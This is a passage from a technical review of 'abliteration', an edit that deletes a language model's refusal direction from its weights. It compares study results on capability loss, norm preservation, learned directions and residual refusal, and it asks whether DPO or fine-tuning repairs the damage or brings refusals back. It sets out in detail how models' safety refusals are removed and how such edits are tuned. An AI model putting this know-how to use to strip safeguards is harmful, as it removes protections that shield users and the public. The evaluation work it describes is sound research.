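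The result comes from one small model and ten test prompts, so it is a reason for caution but doesn't establish a general rule. Zero refusals in ten prompts is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 31%. Petrov also ran no ability benchmarks. His best unmatched edits had a KL divergence of about 0.005 from the original model over 50 tokens of harmless answers, so any topic information in those directions seems to have done little harm. Topic information in the direction is a plausible cause of damage in some models, but removing it isn't always necessary and may also stop the edit from working.

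### Preserving the size of the weights

Orthogonalizing a matrix subtracts part of it, which also makes it slightly smaller. Some practitioners restore each row of the matrix to its original length, or norm, to keep activations at the scale the model was trained with. They say this protects abilities, including reasoning. In an appendix to the 2026 study, Young says that projection and norm preservation together recover much of the ability lost to plain abliteration, and gives GSM8K as an example of such a loss. But Young notes that the support for both ideas comes mainly from blog posts.

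The arithmetic gives some reason for doubt. Each row of the matrix determines one coordinate of the output. If the rows all have the same length and are perpendicular to each other, deleting the refusal direction r multiplies the length of row i by

√(1 − rᵢ²)

The squared coordinates of r add up to 1, so in a model with 4,096 dimensions they average 1/4096, and a typical row shrinks by about 0.01%. Restoring a loss that small should make no noticeable difference. Restoring it could matter if a few coordinates dominate r, which the extreme values in Gemma 3 12B could cause. A row whose coordinate is 0.5 shrinks by 13%. These figures are only a guide, because rows in real matrices aren't exactly perpendicular to one another.

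Restoring the norms can also weaken the edit. After orthogonalization, the rows' contributions along r cancel exactly. If the edit then lengthens some rows more than others, these contributions no longer cancel, and part of the deleted direction returns. Uneven normalization gains have the same effect in Gemma and OLMo models. A norm-preserving edit might therefore appear to protect ability partly because it removes less of the direction.

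A fair test would need four versions of the edit: plain, with projection only, with norm preservation only, and with both. Young's study includes only the plain version and the one with both. Under the same limit on first-token divergence, the ten original models refused an average of 52% of harmful requests after the plain edit and 21% after the combined one. This comparison can't show whether projection or norm preservation is responsible for the larger drop, and it doesn't measure reasoning. To support the claim about reasoning, someone would have to delete the same direction with and without restoring the norms, adjust both edits to leave the same share of refusals, and compare the models on long problems.

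### A direction trained to spare harmless answers

Researchers can search for a refusal direction with fewer side effects instead of guessing what contaminates the existing one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues trained a direction with three goals. Deleting it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and deleting it should leave the answers to harmless requests unchanged. They pursued the third goal by penalizing KL divergence, averaged over about 30 tokens of each harmless answer rather than just the first token.

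They compared this learned direction with a difference-in-means direction from the same layer in seven models. Each cell of the table shows the change in score, in percentage points, first after deleting the difference-in-means direction and then after deleting the learned one instead.

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −8.0 / −4.4 | −0.2 / −1.2 | −0.2 / +0.1 | +0.6 / +0.4 |
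| Gemma 2 9B | −8.3 / −4.4 | +1.3 / −0.1 | +0.6 / −0.4 | −0.1 / +0.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | −4.1 / −1.8 | −2.6 / +0.1 | −1.0 / −0.1 | −1.0 / +2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −3.6 / −2.5 | −1.5 / −0.5 | −0.7 / +0.2 | −1.1 / 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −3.0 / −2.7 | −0.1 / +0.1 | −0.1 / −1.2 | −0.9 / −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −4.4 / −3.1 | −0.7 / −0.1 | +0.9 / 0.0 | −0.9 / −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −7.5 / −2.9 | −1.2 / −0.3 | −1.4 / −0.6 | −1.5 / −0.4 |
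| Average | −5.6 / −3.1 | −0.7 / −0.3 | −0.3 / −0.3 | −0.7 / +0.1 |

On TruthfulQA, the learned direction did better in all seven models, though by only 0.3 points in Qwen2.5 3B. An automatic judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 100, and the two methods averaged 72.1 and 71.9, so the advantage doesn't come from removing less refusal. At least part of the TruthfulQA loss is therefore a side effect of which direction was chosen. More than half of the loss remained with the learned direction, either because removing refusal itself causes it or because the penalty covered the wrong kind of answer.

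The other benchmarks show a smaller advantage. The learned direction gave the higher score in 14 of the 21 comparisons, which would happen by chance about one time in ten. MMLU is a poor test of the two Gemma models here, because the unedited versions scored only 30.5% and 34.8%, and guessing gives 25%. Without them, the average MMLU loss is 1.2 points for difference-in-means and 0.1 for the learned direction. Most of that gap comes from Llama 3 8B and the smallest and largest Qwen models.

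In some cases the learned direction did worse. Qwen2.5 3B lost more on both ARC-Challenge and GSM8K, and Gemma 2 2B lost more on MMLU, but these differences are about a point or less and could easily be noise. The learned direction raised Llama 3 8B's GSM8K score from 63.5% to 66.2%, a gain that isn't statistically significant if the scores are independent. This gain can look like a loss in one of the paper's tables, which lists the size of each change without its sign and shows 2.7 for the learned direction against 1.0 for difference-in-means.

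Wollschläger and colleagues also varied the weight of the penalty in Qwen2.5 3B. Up to a point, a heavier penalty reduced the average benchmark loss, and the edit still overcame refusal almost as well. Beyond that point, its success dropped sharply. Some of the damage in this model was therefore avoidable without making the edit much less effective.

In Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers tested the difference-in-means directions from every combination of layer and token position. Only one could reliably cause refusals and also change harmless answers little enough to pass. Someone who picked a layer by habit could do far more damage to this model than someone who tested the candidates first.

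### Comparing edits at equal residual refusal

An edit may do less damage only because it removes fewer refusals. Suppose edit A leaves 40% of refusals and lowers ability by 1 percentage point, while edit B leaves 5% and lowers ability by 3 points. If a version of A strong enough to leave 5% would lower ability by 4 points, B is the better method, even though the published version of A does less damage.

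The strength of an edit can greatly affect how much damage it does. Removing half of each activation's component along the refusal direction, instead of all of it, moves the activation half as far. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of that distance, so it falls to about a quarter. In FitzGerald and colleagues' experiment on a military model, the relative loss on GPQA Diamond was more than four times as large after the strongest edit as after one that left most refusals in place. Two studies of the same method could therefore report very different losses if they used different strengths.

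Young's 2026 limit on KL divergence doesn't solve this problem, because it holds one measure of change roughly constant but lets refusal vary. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, still refused nearly half of the harmful requests after the plain edit but very few after the combined one. The limit also restricted only 15 of the 24 direction-based edits of the larger models, compared with all eight arbitrary-rank ones. The other nine stayed below the limit for other reasons.

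The limit on permitted divergence can also change which method appears better. Young asked whether arbitrary-rank ablation loses less of its effect on newer models than direction-based edits do. On the prompts used to tune the edits, changing this limit reversed the answer in three of the four larger model pairs. A better comparison would make each edit at several strengths, plot ability against remaining refusal, and measure the loss of ability at the same level of refusal.

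Matching edits by how much refusal remains requires a reliable count of refusals. Young's automatic judge and a search for refusal phrases in the first 100 tokens agreed on average across the 42 edited models but differed by 7.0 percentage points in a typical model. Edits matched by one count could therefore be several points apart by the other. The measured refusal rate also depends on the mix of test prompts. After direction-based edits, Gemma 4 31B's refusal rate was 49 points higher than Gemma 2 27B's on requests for malicious code, but 7 points lower on prompts from public test sets. Two edits that leave the same overall refusal rate might have removed refusals on different subjects, with different effects on ability.

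Broken output needs to be counted separately from refusals. After ablation, RWKV produced jumbled text, which a test that counted only refusals would have recorded as a success.

### Repeating the search

Even a well-matched comparison can mislead if it uses only one edit per method. When Young repeated ten searches on the two small Qwen models, residual refusal changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and every change was statistically significant.

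Young estimated from these pairs that the result of a single search has a standard deviation of 9.2 points, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 16.1. The difference between two independent searches has a standard deviation of 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points. Two methods tried once each would therefore have to differ by about 26 points before the gap clearly exceeded this variation. Three of the repeats also changed a technical setting, and without them the single-search estimate falls to 7.2 points.

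One difference that Young measured between two models disappeared on repetition. After arbitrary-rank ablation, the newer small model's refusal rate was 14.2 points higher than the older one's in the first pair of searches and 0.0 points higher in the second. The first pair alone might have led a reader to conclude that the newer model was harder to edit.

Large differences between methods are more reliable. In the two small models, the choice of method accounted for 94% and 88% of the variation in residual refusal between edits, so chance in the search explained little of it. The plain and combined edits differed by an average of 31 points across ten original models, far more than chance in the search would produce. But detecting a 10-point difference with 80% probability would take about 14 searches for each method. Published comparisons usually use one search per method, so they can identify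 a method that fails badly but not which of two similar methods leaves more refusals or does less harm.

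## Can further training repair an edited model?

Further training can raise an edited model's scores, but no published study seems to have shown that it undoes the damage. In the best-known attempt, preference training brought a model's average score back to its level before abliteration. But similar training produced an even larger gain in the average score of an edited model that had lost almost nothing. Training can also bring refusals back. In an experiment on five edited models, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 6% to 61%.

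### What training could change

Repair training could restore a lost computation in place or move it to another part of the network. In the earlier toy example, ablation turned a feature along (1, 0, 0) into (0.64, −0.48, 0), so a layer that reads the first number got 0.64 instead of 1. Training could restore the signal by making that layer about 1.6 times as sensitive. It could also reroute the signal by changing an earlier layer to write the feature along (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to the refusal direction, and a later layer to read it there. If a feature lies exactly along the deleted direction, only rerouting works, because ablation leaves no signal to amplify.

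Models can learn to work without a direction that has been removed. Young cites a defence in which researchers fine-tune a model while randomly ablating its refusal direction. The model learns to refuse without that direction, and the success rate of attacks falls by about 95%. It is less clear whether a model would relearn arithmetic or coding as readily after an edit.

Further training can also raise a test score without repairing the damage. Suppose an edit removes some of a model's knowledge of chemistry, and training then teaches the model to follow the test's answer format more reliably. The score could return to its old value even though the model has not relearned the chemistry.

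### Direct preference optimization

The best-known repair attempt used direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. For each pair of answers in its training data, DPO makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. It measures both changes against a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it was when training began. For one pair, the loss is

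loss = −log σ(β [log π(w)/π_ref(w) − log π(l)/π_ref(l)])

Here π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities that the model being trained gives to the better and worse answers, and π_ref denotes the reference model's probabilities. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, and β controls how close the model stays to the reference.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives DPO's formula from reinforcement learning. The optimal balance between earning high rewards and staying close to the reference model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(reward/β). Solving for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the request. That term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same request, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

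At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the bracket becomes log 4 and, with β = 0.5, the loss falls to 0.41. The loss would fall by the same amount if the better answer became half as likely and the worse one an eighth as likely. DPO can therefore reduce its loss without making good answers more probable.

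Training on general preference pairs may not restore a particular lost skill, because the model learns only from the differences between the two answers in each pair. If both answers contain the same correct sum but one is better organised, the model learns little about arithmetic from that pair. The reference model doesn't help either, because in repair training it is normally the edited model, so the formula keeps the model being trained close to its damaged state rather than to the original.

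### The first repair attempt

The practice goes back to Labonne's *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (2024). He abliterated Daredevil-8B, a weighted average of nine other Llama 3 8B models, and found that its scores fell on every benchmark. He then trained the edited model on a general set of preference pairs, using DPO because he expected supervised fine-tuning to damage the model further. When he announced the article, he called this healing the model, and in a reply below the announcement he named the performance drop as a limitation of abliteration.

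The table combines scores from Labonne's Hugging Face pages for *Daredevil-8B* and the trained model. AGIEval contains questions from exams written for people, GPT4All is a group of common-sense and reading tests, and BIG-Bench is a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

| Test | Original (%) | After the edit (%) | After DPO (%) | Final difference from the original (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 44.13 | 43.29 | 43.73 | −0.40 |
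| GPT4All | 73.52 | 73.33 | 73.60 | +0.08 |
| TruthfulQA | 59.05 | 57.47 | 59.36 | +0.31 |
| BIG-Bench | 46.77 | 46.17 | 46.80 | +0.03 |
| Average | 55.87 | 55.06 | 55.87 | 0.00 |

The average fell by 0.81 percentage points and rose again by the same amount. TruthfulQA accounted for more than half of the gain, while AGIEval recovered only about half of its loss.

The model's GSM8K score did not recover with the rest. GSM8K is in a second group of six tests, for which Labonne published the edited model's scores only in a chart. The original model scored 73.54% on GSM8K, and the trained model scored 71.80%. On the other five tests, the trained model scored between 0.14 points below the original and 0.55 points above it. Labonne says the GSM8K score didn't improve with training and suggests that the training data needed more mathematics.

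That explanation is plausible, but the shortfall could be chance. It is 23 of the 1,319 problems, about one standard error of the difference if the two scores are independent. In a paired comparison, it would be significant only if the two models got different results on fewer than about 137 problems.

The other differences are smaller still. Both groups of tests include TruthfulQA, and the original model scored 59.05% in one and 59.89% in the other. The test setup therefore changed this score about as much as the edit changed the average.

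The choice of original model adds another problem, because Labonne designed Daredevil-8B to score as high as possible on MMLU. A model chosen for its score probably got some borderline questions right by luck, so almost any later change would tend to lower that score. A control that removed a random direction instead of the refusal direction would show how much of the loss came from this.

Scores for a second model, Llama 3 8B, give more reason to doubt that DPO repaired the damage. Labonne's page for the original also lists scores for Llama 3 8B, a copy edited by another practitioner, and an experimental model that Labonne made by training an edited Llama 3 8B with DPO on the same preference data. Labonne may have started from a different edited copy than the one listed.

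| Model | Average: change after the edit (pp) | Average: change after DPO (pp) | TruthfulQA: change after the edit (pp) | TruthfulQA: change after DPO (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daredevil-8B | −0.81 | +0.81 | −1.58 | +1.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.13 | +1.05 | +0.79 | +1.78 |

Llama gained eight times as much from DPO as it had lost from the edit. On TruthfulQA, the two models gained almost equally from DPO, although the edit had lowered Daredevil's score by 1.6 points and raised Llama's by 0.79. (Llama's rise is an exception to the drop in the 33 comparisons described earlier, but it could easily be chance.) If DPO on these pairs adds about a point to any Llama 3 8B model, that would explain Daredevil's return to its old average without any repair. Two models are too few to establish such a general effect, but they are enough to make a before-and-after comparison unconvincing as evidence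 of repair.

### The missing control

To measure repair, researchers would have to train the unedited original in exactly the same way. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Before training | After the same training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 72 | 2 |
| Edited | 66 | 69 | 3 |
| Gap | 4 | 3 | |

Someone who tests only the edited model will conclude that training recovered three of the four lost points. But the original gained two points from the same training with nothing to repair. The gap closed by only one point:

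repair = (69 − 66) − (72 − 70) = 1

This design requires four scores, and each adds uncertainty to the estimate of repair. If the scores are independent and near 70% on GSM8K, the estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points and must reach about 4.9 points to be significant. Most abliterated models have lost less than that, although a paired analysis would lower the threshold. A test of repair should therefore start with a clearly damaged model, such as the version of Yi 1.5 9B that lost 18.8 points on GSM8K.

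The gap between the edited model and the original can also close without repair, because a weaker model may have more left to learn from the same data. Results for individual questions would help distinguish repair from new ability. With repair, the gains should mainly be on questions that the original solved and the edited model failed, while with new ability, many should be on questions that both had failed.

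Training can greatly change the scores of even an undamaged model, especially when the training data resemble the test. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning damages models, reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, raised its MMLU score from 34.7% to 56.6% and lowered its GSM8K score from 72.2% to 70.6%. Medical questions can hardly have taught the model that much about MMLU's 57 subjects, so it probably learned to give answers it already knew in the format the test requires. If an edit had first lowered this model's MMLU score by two points, the same training would have seemed to repair the damage, with a gain about ten times the loss.

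It is hard to predict whether fine-tuning will raise or lower a model's ability scores. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning can improve some scores and that its effects vary between models and tasks.

No published study appears to have run the four-way comparison for ability on a model edited to remove refusal. Most of the edited models that people have audited also had no further training. In *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics*, an unreviewed audit on Hugging Face, only three of the 23 versions tested combine abliteration with fine-tuning. Their scores could measure repair only if someone also trained the unedited model on the same data.

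### Repair after pruning

Researchers have compared the effects of fine-tuning on intact models and on pruned ones, which have had some of their weights deleted to save memory. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) pruned half the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which raised its perplexity to 921. A short period of fine-tuning brought it down to 24. The same kind of training had no measurable effect on uncompressed models, so it repaired the damage from pruning rather than improving models in general.

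That result shows that fine-tuning can repair a network, but the pruned model was far more damaged than an ablated model usually is. The pruned model's improvement, converted to loss, was 3.6 nats per token, whereas ablation typically raises the loss on the original model's own answers by only about 0.02. Training that restores a nearly collapsed model may do nothing to fix a subtle fault in multi-step reasoning, and perplexity might not show whether the fault remains.

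Mathematics also recovers slowly after pruning. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) removed layers from chat models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and then retrained them. Mathematics and function calling (operating software tools) collapsed in every model family and were the slowest to recover, but the collapse was not visible in aggregate scores. The retraining data were aligned with the benchmarks, so the models may have recovered less on other kinds of task. Labonne's result on GSM8K fits this pattern, although his model had lost far less.

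Another approach is to train the damaged model to match the next-token probabilities of a reference model that still has the lost ability, by minimising the KL divergence between the two distributions. *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) applied this to compressed models and to models that had forgotten skills during fine-tuning, but not to models edited to remove refusal. For an edited model, the natural reference would be the original, which still has the lost abilities but also still refuses.

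Training the edited model to copy a reference model may not be necessary. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* compared this approach with plain fine-tuning on pruned models and found small differences that did not consistently favour either method.

### Does refusal come back?

Ordinary training data often contain a few refusals, which may be enough to teach an edited model to refuse again. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) removed refusal from five models, then fine-tuned them on a large general set of instructions and answers, of which they estimate about 0.1% are refusals. They also fine-tuned the unedited models in the same way, so refusal can be compared between edited and unedited models, before and after fine-tuning. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

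| Model | Original (%) | Edited (%) | Original after fine-tuning (%) | Edited after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97 | 8 | 99 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 1 | 99 | 51 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98 | 4 | 96 | 45 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99 | 12 | 98 | 86 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60 | 4 | 79 | 62 |
| Average | 90 | 6 | 94 | 61 |

Fine-tuning raised refusal by 55 percentage points in the edited models and by only 4 in the originals. Most of the rise in the edited models therefore came from reversing the edit's effect rather than from a general effect of the training. Fine-tuning closed between 46% and 86% of the gap between each edited model and its original.

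After fine-tuning, the edited SOLAR model refused 62% of the requests, slightly more than the original model's 60% before fine-tuning, and Glass and colleagues count this as a complete reversal. But in the control, the same training raised the unedited model's rate to 79%. The edited model's refusal rate was therefore still 17 points lower than it probably would have been without the edit, a difference of 2.7 standard errors.

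Reinforcement learning from human feedback had almost no such effect, and the edited models refused an average of 7% afterward. The training data included harmful requests but no example refusals, and a separate model gave harmful answers low scores. An edited model that almost never refuses rarely produces a refusal that could earn a higher score. The two kinds of training also used different data and settings, so Glass and colleagues warn against treating the contrast as a comparison of methods. They didn't test DPO. Labonne describes his trained model as uncensored but doesn't report how many requests it refused.

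Glass and colleagues found that fine-tuning an edited model writes the deleted direction back into the weights only to a very small extent, even though one might expect refusal to return this way. For each edited matrix W, the row rᵀW determines which inputs make the layer write along the refusal direction r, and by how much. Fine-tuning after the refusal edit changed this row about 2.5 times as much as the corresponding row for a random direction, but reversed only 0.3% of the edit on average. In the models with full orthogonalization, the change was almost perpendicular to the original row, so the layers wrote along r in response to different inputs than before.

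Refusal therefore seems to have returned in some other way, though Glass and colleagues did not identify how. They measured only the matrices they had edited, and they didn't ablate the direction again after training to see whether refusal still depended on it. Someone who finds the edit intact in the weights can't tell from that whether the model refuses.

The experiment included no ability benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether lost skills return along with refusals. Running such benchmarks on the same four groups of models would test this.

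Research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model, suggests that restoring a model's other abilities can undo some of the removal. *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026) edits a model to forget hazardous knowledge and then trains it to recover other abilities. Omitting the recovery stage lowered MMLU by 5.9 points. When the researchers kept that stage but dropped the constraint that protects the forgetting, they got their highest MMLU score, but accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge rose from 29.0% to 44.6%. Repair training could similarly bring back refusals in a model edited to remove them, so any report of recovered ability should include a new count of refusals.

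### Fine-tuning instead of ablation

Fine-tuning can also remove refusal without deleting any direction, and the measured loss in performance can be just as small. In the *Shadow Alignment* experiment, fine-tuning barely changed Llama 2 13B's MMLU score, and the model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained kept nearly all of its TruthfulQA score. However, when Arditi and colleagues compared fine-tuning with ablation on Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning moved the model further from the original.

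Fine-tuning changes much more than the refusal direction. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) examined models that had lost refusal through training on a few examples. Their weights changed 2.1 to 2.5 times as much along the refusal direction as along a random one, but because the space has thousands of dimensions, this was still well under 1% of the total change. The rest may be harmless, but it could affect other abilities in many more ways than deleting a single direction could.

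The abilities a model acquired last are probably the most at risk. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) fine-tuned chat models on new facts and found the largest losses in instruction following, mathematics and coding. Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell by about 8 to 15 points, while MMLU scores hardly changed. The more an ability had improved when developers turned the base model into a chat model, the more it declined afterwards (correlation about 0.9). Teaching a model new facts may disturb it more than training it on 100 examples of compliance would. Still, fine-tuning meant to repair an abliterated model could weaken the mathematical and coding skills it is supposed to restore.

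None of these studies compares the ability scores of fine-tuned and ablated models that refuse equally often. Such a comparison would also depend on the training answers, because a fine-tuned model picks up their style and mistakes as it learns to comply. Ablation uses no example answers, so it can't introduce faults of that kind or teach the model anything new.
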